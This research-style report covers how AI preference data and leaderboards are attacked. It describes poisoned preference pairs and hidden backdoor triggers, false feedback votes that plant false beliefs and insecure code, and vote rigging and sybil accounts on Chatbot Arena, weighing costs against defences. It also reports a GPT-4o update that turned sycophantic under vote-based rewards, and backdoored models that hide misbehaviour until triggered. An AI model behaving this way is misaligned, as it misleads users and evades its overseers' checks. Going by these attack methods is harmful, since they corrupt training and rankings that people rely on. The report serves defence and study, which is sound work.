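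Souly and colleagues did not test preference training, where the evidence is thin. PoisonBench kept the dataset the same size, so the number and share of poisoned pairs rose together. Baumgärtner and colleagues come closest to separating the two, because they also tried the same mix of 2,000 pairs on Stanford Human Preferences, where it made up only 0.6% of the data. The reward model there scored planted answers above honest winners 79% of the time, up from 65%, whereas on HH-RLHF the rate rose from 22% to 88%. This hints that dilution still gives preference data some protection, but the datasets also differ in other ways, as their unequal starting rates show.

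### What a test for natural shift would measure

Tests for natural shift usually report average accuracy, sometimes along with accuracy for the worst-served group. Suppose a reward model agrees with honest raters on 72% of pairs, whatever the topic. An attacker then corrupts one topic that makes up 0.5% of prompts, and agreement there drops to zero. Average accuracy falls by 0.005 × 72, or 0.36 percentage points. In a test with 10,000 pairs, chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.45 points. Even if the model had been perfect before the attack, its average accuracy would have fallen by only 0.5 points.

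Whether a group's accuracy reveals more depends on who asks about the topic. The table uses the largest and smallest groups from the TPO experiments, which have 40% and 3% of the data. In each case, it assumes that the group asks all the questions on the corrupted topic.

| What the developer measures | Share of its pairs on the topic | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5% | 72.0% | 71.6% |
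| The group with 40% of the data | 1.25% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| The group with 3% of the data | 16.7% | 72.0% | 60.0% |
| The topic alone | 100% | 72.0% | 0% |

Only the small group's result would cause alarm. If people in all groups ask about the topic equally often, every group loses the same 0.36 points, and the worst-group figure is as uninformative as the average. If the behaviour needs a trigger that no test prompt contains, the scores don't change. In PoisonBench, most models behaved within 2% of their clean versions when the trigger was absent.

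Test scores can even improve after an attack if the developer takes test pairs from the same poisoned supply, because the model gets credit for reproducing the false labels. Group-robust training has the same problem. It would count a group as well served because the model's output matches the attacker's labels.

A developer can find a corrupted topic with relatively few comparisons by testing topics one by one with trusted raters. Ten comparisons on each of 200 topics would take 2,000 in all. A reward model whose training had reversed a topic would agree with the raters on none of the ten. A sound model with 72% accuracy would agree on two or fewer in only about one topic in a thousand. Triggers are harder to find because nobody can list every phrase an attacker might choose, though a phrase similar to the trigger may have a weaker version of its effect. When Fu and colleagues planted a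 trigger that lowered one model's helpfulness by 48 points, six paraphrases of it lowered helpfulness by between 2 and 19 points.

The attacker also has to keep the behaviour hidden. In the *SilentCall* experiments, the model learned from the clean examples to misbehave only after the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour appeared without the trigger and was easy to catch.

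### What filters caught

Developers could try to remove poisoned pairs before training, but most filters tested so far have caught few of them. Wang and colleagues dropped the 5% of pairs with the highest loss, which reduced the share of prompts with longer answers from 73% to 65%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. RankPoison had avoided flipping pairs whose answers differed greatly in score, so the pairs it flipped probably had ordinary losses, and the filter removed honest judgements that were hard to learn.

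*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports an even clearer failure in supervised fine-tuning. The poisoned examples trained a model to refuse certain requests, and refusals are easy to learn. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half at random would have removed.

Anomaly detectors flag unusual records rather than records with high losses. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested several on poisoned preference pairs for image generation, each set to wrongly flag 5% of clean pairs. The detectors that used reward scores caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs. At that rate, if 1,000 of 100,000 pairs were poisoned, a detector would flag about 86 of them along with 4,950 clean ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary mathematics exercises, then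 tried anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, because they looked like normal exercises.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also consider their poison very hard to detect, but they base this on how closely the planted answers resemble honest ones and did not run a detector. Checking answer length might have worked, since on HH-RLHF the planted answer was longer than the honest winner in 77% of comparisons. Counting company names would probably have exposed the poison too, because all 2,000 added pairs named the same company. Neither check would catch an annotator who only flips labels, since the text stays the same. According to *SAFER* (2025), earlier researchers got past conventional defences by flipping as few as 0.3% of labels.

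Changing the training method has helped only modestly. PoisonBench tested an attack meant to make a model's answers less helpful or more harmful when a trigger is present. The attack lowered quality by an average of 30.0 points under DPO and 28.6 under rDPO, the noise correction that did so badly against targeted flips. The drop was 22.7 points under IPO, a variant of DPO that is less prone to overfitting, but IPO's answers without the trigger also changed more than DPO's did.

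Limiting which training data one supplier can reach looks more promising. The Best-of-Venom attack put the same poison in both the reward model's comparisons and the example answers that the chatbot imitated. Baumgärtner and colleagues also had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned chatbot's answers. It rarely picked a planted answer in the early stages, and began to do so only after most of the available answers mentioned the target. They therefore recommend taking the two kinds of data from different sources, or at least using a trusted source for the comparisons.

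Developers can train models on some tasks without raters. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when fixed rules decide the reward, such as checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, there are no preference labels to poison. But fixed rules can't decide matters of preference, such as how much explanation people want when they ask how to boil an egg.

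## Users who steer a chatbot through its feedback button

A chatbot user has less control over the training data than a supplier who can write answers, because the model writes the answers the user rates. But the user chooses the prompt and decides whether to press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, lists such votes as a way to poison a model without access to the developer's internal systems.

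*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, later revised) tested this attack. A few hundred votes made a small model choose false statements over true ones in multiple-choice questions. When the model answered freely, it rarely produced false facts or false news, but it did produce insecure code.

### Why the choice of prompt matters

A vote can only reward or punish an answer that the model has given. If the model almost never makes a false claim, an attacker who asks ordinary questions will rarely get a chance to reward it. But a suitable prompt makes the claim a likely answer, so the attacker in effect chooses which answers get voted on.

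The prompt also affects how far each vote moves the model. Suppose the model has only two possible answers to a prompt and gives the false one with probability *p*. The attacker votes for the false answer whenever it appears and against the true one otherwise. The average push towards the false answer is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 if *p* is 50% and about 0.01 if *p* is 1% or 99%, so a vote moves the model about 25 times as far, on average, when the two answers are equally likely. The attacker also wants a prompt that resembles other people's questions, so that the effect carries over to the answers they get.

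Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from votes on single answers instead of pairs. For an answer *y* and a vote *f*, which is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, the loss is

$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\log q(y)-z_0]\big)$$

The ratio *q* is the same as in DPO, and *z*₀ measures how far the model has moved overall on that prompt. Repeating a vote stays effective for a long time. If β is 0.1, as in the study, and we ignore *z*₀, a thumbs-up still has 89% of its original strength after training has made the answer a thousand times more likely.

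### Invented animals, false news and insecure code

Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters. In the basic experiment, 10% of the 2,000 votes in the training set came from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users. The researchers then compared the probabilities the model assigned to a true and a false statement.

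The researchers first wrote false answers about two invented animals directly into the training data to measure what an attacker with privileged access could do. Ordinary users can't do this, so the result is an upper bound on what they could achieve.

| False content | Who wrote the false answers | False votes in training | False option chosen before | False option chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
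| Invented animals | The attacker (upper bound) | 200 | 5% | 97% |
| Invented animals | The model | 200 | 5% | 51–65% |
| Financial news | The model | 250–1,000 | 34% | 75–87% |
| Insecure code | The model | 2,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

For the invented animals, the 65% came from prompts closer to what an ordinary user would ask. The code attack taught the model to leave out a check that a website is genuine. It is a weaker demonstration of what one user could do, because it needed ten times as many false votes as the attack with invented animals, and those votes made up 40% of a set of 5,000.

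The attacks barely affected general ability. On TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, the model scored 63.2% before training, 62.9% after the privileged attack and around 60% after the attacks through votes.

The attack was less dangerous in open conversation than the multiple-choice results suggest. In the revised version, Hilel and colleagues also asked open questions and had another model, GPT-4o, judge the replies. Answers about the invented animals and the news barely changed. The model had learned to favor a false statement when shown one, but seldom made the statement itself. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of replies. The percentages from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable, because the open questions used different training settings to reduce the risk of the model's free answers collapsing.

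Hilel and colleagues also repeated the basic attack with DPO, using the same model and data, and the attack had a weak effect. How much a user can influence the model therefore depends on the training method. The evidence comes from tests on one model, using two invented animals, four headlines and one flaw in code.

### How close this is to a real provider

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The training data contained a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. An attacker's 200 added hearts would make up about 0.2% of the hearts and 0.02% of the data, compared with 10% in the laboratory.

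Meta's procedure also puts more steps between a vote and the chatbot. KTO trains the chatbot directly on the attacker's prompts and the answers to them. Meta instead used votes to train a reward model, which had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 alongside weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The chatbot then wrote four replies to a prompt and was trained on the best one. If a false claim has a 1% chance of appearing in each reply, it appears in at least one of the four only 3.9% of the time. Even if the reward model scored the claim highly, training would rarely reinforce it unless the training prompts included the attacker's own.

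Other features of the system would help an attacker. Han and colleagues did no major filtering of the votes and kept adversarial examples, relying on the safety reward to correct the resulting bias against justified refusals. A safety reward might not penalize a harmless-looking falsehood about an obscure topic. The reward model trained on hearts was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

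Some providers update their models much faster. Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, can produce a new version from live user interactions every five hours. According to Daily Dose of DS, an educational site, Cursor's rewards include signs such as whether the user kept a suggested edit, and the company tests each version for regressions before release. Quick updates leave people less time to examine the feedback and could let an attacker learn sooner whether an attempt worked. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial providers may already have filters that block their attack.

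### When honest votes dilute false ones

A few dishonest votes have little effect if many honest users vote on the same question. Suppose a chatbot sometimes recommends twelve minutes for a soft-boiled egg. Honest users give that answer a thumbs-down 90% of the time, and an attacker adds 50 thumbs-ups.

| Honest votes on the answer | Approval without the attacker | Approval with 50 false votes |
|---|---|---|
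| 10,000 | 10% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 14.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 85% |
| 0 | No votes | 100% |

The last row is for a question that only the attacker asks, such as one about an invented animal. A million honest votes about eggs would reduce the attacker's share of the dataset to 0.005%, but the false answer would still have 100% approval.

Even a common topic can get few votes. If users voted as rarely as Meta's users gave hearts, 10,000 answers about a topic would get only about ten honest votes. If nine of those were thumbs-downs and one was a thumbs-up, nine false thumbs-ups would give the wrong answer a majority.

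Approval is only a rough guide to what a model learns, because votes on one topic also affect similar topics. But adding ordinary votes offers little protection under the training procedure that Hilel and colleagues used, which went through the data once in batches of 33. With 1,000 false votes and 2,000 ordinary ones, training takes 91 steps. With 10,000 ordinary votes, it takes 333, but each false vote still contributes a thirty-third of one step. The ordinary votes weaken the attack only to the extent that they train the model in the opposite direction. They protect better if the provider trains on a fixed number of votes drawn at random from a growing pool. A draw of 10,000 votes from a million would include, on average, only two of 200 false ones.

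The news experiment roughly fits this account. With 1,000 false votes, the model chose the false headline 85% of the time when training included 2,000 ordinary votes and 73% of the time when it included 10,000. Without false votes, the figures were 27% and 32%. The extra ordinary votes therefore cut the attack's effect only from 58 percentage points to 41, even though they cut the share of false votes from 33% to 9%. The number of false votes again mattered more than their share.

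This experiment tests only the situation in the last row of the table, because none of the simulated honest users voted on the false headlines. UltraFeedback was also part of Zephyr's original training, and Hilel and colleagues expected further training on it to have little effect on the model. Honest votes about the same companies and events would probably have counteracted the attack better.

### When the votes are honest

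Users' votes can mislead training even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after its release was complete. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes that the combined changes in the update weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their votes probably made the problem worse.

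OpenAI's usual checks missed the sycophancy. Offline test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user response. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

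A defence against fake or repeated votes would not have prevented this, because many people really did prefer agreeable answers. Group-robust training might not have helped either, since flattery can please every group. The votes recorded what users enjoyed at the time, but OpenAI needed to know whether the answers were good for them.

Han and colleagues saw a similar effect at Meta. Giving hearts the larger weight increased their frequency by 28%, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Users often gave a heart to close a conversation, and the model had learned to produce the farewells that accompanied those hearts.

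### When the model shapes the comparisons

Even raters who reliably choose the better answer can teach a model something they don't want. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (ICML 2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering* how this can happen when the model's own answers link an unwanted feature to quality. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that did not, mainly when the prompt contained a common phrase. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the four answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

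In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. The preference labels didn't record why an answer had won, so the reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality. After training with either PPO or DPO, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

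As in the feedback-button attack, the outcome depended on which answers the rater had to choose between. A rater could reject a poor answer that lacked the word "AI", but could choose a good one that lacked it only if the model had written one. In a version where answers with and without the word were about equally good, the word did not become more common.

The rise to 100% also depended on starting from an unusual model. When Hahm and colleagues used the biased comparisons to train two ordinary models, mentions of "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. Biased comparisons can therefore affect a model that did not produce them, though much less. In another test, the researchers trained a reward model on an ordinary dataset mixed with biased pairs, then used it to choose among the original model's answers. Mentions of "AI" increased even when only 5% of the pairs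 were biased.

Reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited mentions of "AI" only when they also improved answers less. Two of them kept mentions to 59% and 67%, but the trained models' answers beat the starting model's only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, answers won more than 90% of the time, but mentions reached 100%. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between the word and answer quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in normal training. An attacker who could influence an earlier stage of training might create such a link, and honest raters would then strengthen it without any false votes.

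### Limiting what one user can teach

Email providers faced false feedback years before chatbots did. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports that spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam". At least four large attempts took place between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein advises developers to limit how many examples each user can contribute, or to give each further example less weight.

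With a cap of five votes per user, an attacker who wants 200 votes needs 40 accounts. If a user's second vote counts for half, the third for a third and so on, 200 votes from one user count as about 5.9 and 1,000 as about 7.5. Fake accounts can defeat either rule. The provider must also apply the rule while it still knows which votes came from the same user. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company separates feedback from user IDs before using it. A company that does this can enforce a cap before the separation or replace each ID with a code used only for counting.

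User-level differential privacy is a stricter version of the same idea, in which changing everything one user contributed must hardly alter the probability of any training result. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies it to preference data but also defines a weaker form that covers only the user's votes and treats the prompts and answers as public. The weaker form limits the effect of false votes on given answers, but its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who also chooses the prompts.

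A cap alone is not enough for a question that only the attacker asks, because five unopposed votes still give 100% approval. A provider can wait until, say, ten independent users have voted for similar answers before training on those votes. This would also stop one account from spreading its votes over many rare topics. The provider should group votes by the claim in the answer as well as by the prompt, since the attacker's prompt may look different from an ordinary question. A surprising claim that first appeared in the user's own message is another reason to leave the vote out.

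Votes on topics with too few voters can go to a human reviewer instead of into training. These topics include rare diseases and languages with few speakers, where a handful of users may be the only people able to correct the model. Holding back their votes protects the model from one false expert, but it also keeps the corrections of several real experts out of training.

Training for robustness to natural shift can give rare topics more influence. If an attacker's prompts had made up the smallest group in the TPO experiments and the votes on them had been hard for the model to fit, the group radius could have raised that group's weight from 3% to 23%.

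Bursztein also recommends comparing a new model with the previous one before release and testing it on a trusted set of examples. For feedback attacks, the provider can take the test topics from the votes, because the attacker has to vote on the target topic or something close to it. The provider can ask both models ordinary questions about each topic that received votes and have trusted reviewers examine the answers that changed. Some questions should be multiple-choice, because Hilel and colleagues found false beliefs in multiple-choice answers that hardly appeared in the model's open answers.

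## Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Votes from a feedback button affect other people only after a company has trained a model on them. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes, a false vote goes straight into the ranking. Two studies from January 2025 simulated such attacks. One concluded that hundreds of votes could raise a model's rank, and the other estimated that an attack would take roughly a thousand. The studies counted votes differently, and both figures understate the work involved because an attacker may have to go through dozens of comparisons for each useful vote.

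### Why a rank is worth money

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, sees answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. It calls each comparison a battle. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once and ranks the language models by score. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. Old votes count as much as new ones, so a false vote keeps affecting the scores until the site removes it.

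According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), rankings like this one affect which models people use, how companies advertise them and where investors put their money. People also bet on the leaderboard. Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on March 31* records $936,000 of trading by 2,210 people in a market on which company's model would have the highest Arena score at noon on March 31, 2025. Someone with a large bet has a reason to rig the votes even if they have no connection to the company.

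### Recognising a model without its name

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names so that visitors judge only the answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), who worked with the site's developers, showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that models can be identified from their answers. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to recognise each model by how often it used particular words. With well-chosen questions, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models. Even using only the length of an answer worked better than chance. Collecting the answers to 200 questions cost at most $440.

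An attacker trying to identify a model has an advantage over somebody trying to identify the author of an arbitrary text, because the attacker chooses the question. The site discards votes if an answer reveals the model's name, but it can't remove a model's style without changing the answers that visitors are supposed to judge.

Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained a language model to recognise a target model's answers. Given two answers to an Arena question, it picked the target's answer 91% to 100% of the time for three leading models, and it did almost as well without seeing the question. But better recognition helped the attacker surprisingly little. In a simulation that raised a model from fifth place to first, the attacker needed 22,200 battles with the new detector and 26,400 with one that used only the number of characters. Disguising the models' styles would therefore have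 to work very well to make much difference.

### Votes in battles between other models

An attacker can promote a model by voting for it whenever it appears, but with 129 models drawn equally often, a given model appears in only about one battle in 65. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can also promote a model by voting in battles where it does not appear.

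Suppose model A has won 60 of its 100 battles against model C, and model B has won 61 of its 100 against C. A and B have never battled each other. The Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A because B has the better record against their common opponent. An attacker who wants A to rank higher casts two false votes for C over B. B's record falls to 61 wins in 102 battles, or 59.8%, and A takes the lead without appearing in either battle. On the real leaderboard, chains of common opponents connect the models, so a vote in almost any battle shifts the other scores slightly.

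Min and colleagues simulated vote rigging by adding false votes to about 1.7 million real ones. They promoted six models that started, on average, in 92nd place. When the attacker knew the models' identities, 20,000 votes raised the targets by about four places if the attacker favoured the target whenever it appeared, and by about ten if the attacker also voted strategically in the other battles. The second strategy still gained five or six places when the target never appeared in the attacker's battles.

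Even when 100,000 honest votes were cast alongside the 20,000 false ones, the attack's gain shrank by at most two places in the ranking. Hiding the voting record would not help much either, because a version of the attack that used only the public leaderboard scores did about as well as one that used the full record.

### Hundreds of votes or thousands of battles

Huang and colleagues used a similar record of 1.7 million votes, but their attacker voted only after recognising the target. They counted these votes separately from all the battles the attacker had to open. The table gives some of their results for a detector assumed to be right 95% of the time.

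| Change in one model's rank | Votes cast | Battles opened |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

"Roughly a thousand votes" therefore means about 65,000 battles. Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions. The third-place model was hard to move because it already had 77,509 votes, so each new vote changed its score very little.

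Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, and explain in a footnote that their "votes" correspond to the other study's "interactions", the battles in the last column. The smallest number of votes in their detailed results is 5,000, which raised models by five places from around 92nd. That is about 1,000 votes per place, so hundreds of votes would be surprisingly few, though a few hundred might be enough to gain a single place where many models have similar scores. The top of the leaderboard was much harder to change. Of 22 other models they tried to promote, the three that started in the top five rose by at most one place.

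Later papers have sometimes omitted this distinction. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes Min and colleagues as showing that a few hundred votes can significantly change the *top* rankings, which is a stronger claim than Min and colleagues' tables support.

Cho and Kim ran both strategies on the same 140,000 battles. When the attacker voted only if the target model appeared, moving it from fifth place to first took 1,618 votes over 45,800 battles. When the attacker also voted against the three top models, it took 3,066 votes but only 22,200 battles, about half as many. For a site estimating its own risk, the number of battles is more useful than the number of votes, since every battle takes time and leaves a trace.

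The difficulty of rigging a ranking also depends on how close the scores are. Fleisig and colleagues found that false votes promoted a model most easily when many others had slightly higher scores. Similarly, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, an audit of honest votes found that removing two ratings, or 0.003% of the total, was enough to replace the top model. An attacker may need more than two votes, because the auditors could search the whole record for the two most influential ratings and delete them, while an attacker can only add votes in whatever battles come up. The two leading models were practically tied, though, so there was very little basis for calling either one "best".

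All these attacks were simulations. The researchers didn't try to move models on the live site, whose filters would have made the work harder.

### One person with many accounts

If a single visitor opened 18,000 battles, the site's operators would probably notice. In the voting record that Huang and colleagues used, 477,322 users cast an average of 3.5 votes each. An attacker who kept every account to that average would need about 5,100 accounts for 18,000 battles.

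The computer scientist John Douceur described the general problem in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*, about computer networks that have no central authority. Each computer sees only the messages that reach it, so it cannot tell whether ten messages come from ten participants or from one using ten names. Douceur considered asking participants to prove that they each have their own resources, for example by solving a puzzle. But someone with ten times the usual computing power can still pass as ten participants. If the participants don't all have to solve their puzzles at the same time, one person can solve them one after another and collect as many identities as they like. Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, only a trusted authority that vouches for identities can rule the attack out.

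This defeats any rule that relies on a limit to the share of bad raters. Suppose 1,000 honest people vote, and the site uses a rule that gives sound results as long as no more than 20% of voters are dishonest. With 250 fake accounts, exactly 20% of the 1,250 voters are fake. One more account breaks the assumption. In general, if there are *n* honest voters and the rule tolerates a share ε of false ones, the attacker needs more than

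$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,n$$

accounts. Even the median, which tolerates any share below one half, fails against 1,000 fake accounts. The mathematics behind such a rule is still correct, but it says nothing about whether the share of fake voters will stay below the limit.

If each account costs the attacker $10, breaking the 20% rule costs $2,510 and breaking the median costs $10,000. If accounts are free, both attacks cost nothing. Robust statistics and identity checks therefore work best together, because robust statistics determine how many accounts an attacker needs and identity checks determine the price of each account.

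Group-robust training is even more vulnerable to vote rigging because it gives extra weight to small, badly served groups, and forty fake accounts that consistently disagree with everyone else can pass for one.

### Making false votes expensive

Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

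Here *N* is the number of battles or votes, *m* is how many of them one account can make before the site blocks it, and the *c* terms are the costs of an account, a single action and building the detector. The brackets mean rounding up. With no defences, one free account is enough and the attacker pays only for the detector, at most $440. If the site instead allows 50 battles per account, and each account costs $1 and each battle costs a cent, opening 18,000 battles takes 360 accounts and costs $980 in total. If an account costs $10, the total is $4,220.

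Requiring a login makes vote rigging harder because an attacker has to obtain hundreds of email addresses or phone numbers, while most honest visitors already have one. But a login shuts out people who have no suitable account, and others may not want a company to connect their questions with their identity. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. In that case, a defence against fake voters would cause a natural shift in who votes and what they ask.

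Rate limits lower *m*. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on ordinary users' habits, perhaps setting it at the median. A limit that low would restrict up to half of honest users, including those who vote most. A limit per network address can also restrict people who share a connection, such as students at a university.

A CAPTCHA is a small test meant to separate people from programs. Attackers can pay commercial services to solve CAPTCHAs, so the tests make each action more expensive but do not keep attackers out altogether. The tests also take up honest visitors' time, and people with poor eyesight may find some of them difficult or impossible.

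Huang and colleagues also propose rejecting previously used questions. An attacker who had to build a new detector for every question would pay about $2.20 each time, or nearly $40,000 for 18,000 battles. This defence assumes that a detector works only on the questions it was trained on. However, Min and colleagues found that their classifier still recognised models on new questions, and Cho and Kim tested theirs on questions it had not seen. An attacker may therefore avoid most of the extra cost.

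### Odd votes and honest minorities

A site can also look for suspicious voters. Huang and colleagues designed a test that calculates how likely a user's votes would be if they came from a typical visitor. It flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated typical visitors have votes that unlikely. The test caught attackers who voted at random in battles without their target model, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those battles.

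To catch attackers who copy the published ranking, Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores. These attackers will then disagree with honest voters in a recognisable way. Larger alterations make them easier to catch but put more models in the wrong order in the published ranking.

Min and colleagues ran the same kind of test on attacks that use every battle. One version was easy to detect until the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally. Detection then fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The version that relies only on public scores was hard to detect even without any disguise.

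The test would also flag some honest voters. Applied to all 477,322 users in the record, a threshold of 1% would wrongly flag almost 4,800 even if everyone shared the typical visitor's tastes. People with unusual tastes would be more likely to be flagged. Someone who always prefers the shorter answer will often vote against highly ranked models that write at length, and those votes can resemble a rigging campaign. As with the ten ratings, the votes alone aren't enough to tell whether an unusual voter is dishonest.

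Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a vote if the losing model's past record made it a strong favourite. Even a strict version, which applied whenever the favourite had more than a 70% chance of winning, left the attacker with a gain of six or seven places instead of about ten. The filter also deletes honest votes for the underdog. If one model really wins 80% of its battles against another, the filter deletes the 20% it loses, and the record shows it winning every time. If tastes later change so that the weaker model wins most battles, the filter will delete those votes too. A leaderboard that used it would gain some protection against false votes but lose its ability to follow natural preference shift.

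### Rigging the ranking with honest votes

Fleisig and colleagues found that an attacker can raise a model's rank by asking the kinds of questions it answers well and voting for whichever answer is better. The attacker doesn't need to cast false votes or identify the models. They simulated this by adding up to 10,000 copies of real battles in a single language to a set of over 100,000 votes for 55 models. Extra battles in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. In some cases, 500 extra battles were enough to change a model's rank.

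Tests for suspicious votes help little here, since every vote is the one an honest visitor would have cast. The attack changes the mix of prompts, as natural shift does, except that somebody chose the change. A method for natural shift can therefore help. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that thousands of extra prompts in Hungarian would not make Hungarian count for more.

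The same correction gives false votes more influence in small groups. The data covers about 40 languages. If each language had equal weight, one battle in a language with only 20 battles would have 1/800 of the total weight, instead of about 1/100,000. A handful of false votes in that language would then have as much effect as more than a hundred times as many would otherwise. A site that weights groups equally therefore needs a minimum number of independent voters in each group, as a chatbot provider does for votes on rare topics.

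Companies can also influence the ranking by submitting extra models. A new model that usually beats the favoured model's rival but loses to the favoured model lowers the rival's score relative to the favoured model's. In the simulation, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised the favoured model by up to 15 places, and combining this with chosen questions raised one model by 45 places. Fleisig and colleagues tested a scoring rule that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It reduced the largest gain from extra models from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

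A leaderboard with more votes is harder to rig, but only in proportion to the number of votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that raising a model two or three places often took false votes amounting to less than 2% of the total, or 2,000 votes in their data. On Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000. The site's leaderboards for specialised tasks such as coding and search are closer in size to the simulation, so rigging them takes far fewer votes.

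### Changes to the site in 2025 and 2026

Both research groups warned the site's developers in the summer and autumn of 2024, before publishing. Huang and colleagues report that by January 2025 the developers were already blocking bots, limiting how often people could vote and looking for malicious users, and were adding logins and a CAPTCHA service. The developers said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most effective attacks in the simulations were also the hardest to notice.

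The site has since been renamed LMArena and then Arena. In its policy, last updated in April 2026, Arena promises openness about the ranking. It publishes the code that calculates the scores and a fraction of the votes, so outsiders can check that the scores follow from the published votes. The policy does not cover logins, CAPTCHAs or the removal of suspicious votes, so outsiders cannot check whether 1,000 votes came from 1,000 people.

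The policy does address another way to gain an advantage. Companies may test several versions of an unreleased model under anonymous labels and see the scores privately. If a company tests ten equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, just by luck. Arena marks such a model's score as preliminary until it has received enough new votes after its release. These votes remove the advantage of a lucky score if they are honest.

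Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a larger change in May 2026, when the site started counting votes from battles it had created out of 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats. This adds many more votes from people who came to get something done, which should make attacks harder. The new votes also had two biases, because voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena could estimate both effects and correct the scores because it knew which side each answer was on and which company's model had come before. It cannot correct for a vote-rigging campaign in the same way, because it has no record of which votes belong to one.

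In June 2026 the site also launched Agent Arena, which ranks models that carry out longer tasks. Its scores draw on both votes and user actions, such as downloading a file, asking for another attempt or correcting the model. Fake accounts could imitate these actions, but an attacker would have to stage a whole working session instead of just clicking once.

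## Colluding and fake workers in paid crowdsourcing

On crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, requesters pay many people to complete small tasks. Developers collect much of their preference data this way. Requesters know more about these workers than Chatbot Arena's operators knew about its visitors, because each account builds up a record of many answers. Requesters use this record to decide whom to trust. Colluding workers can exploit this by answering most questions well and lying on a few.

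### Weighing workers by their record

The simplest way to combine several workers' answers to the same question is to take the majority answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) credits a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues with showing that the combined judgements of non-experts can match those of experts on language tasks.

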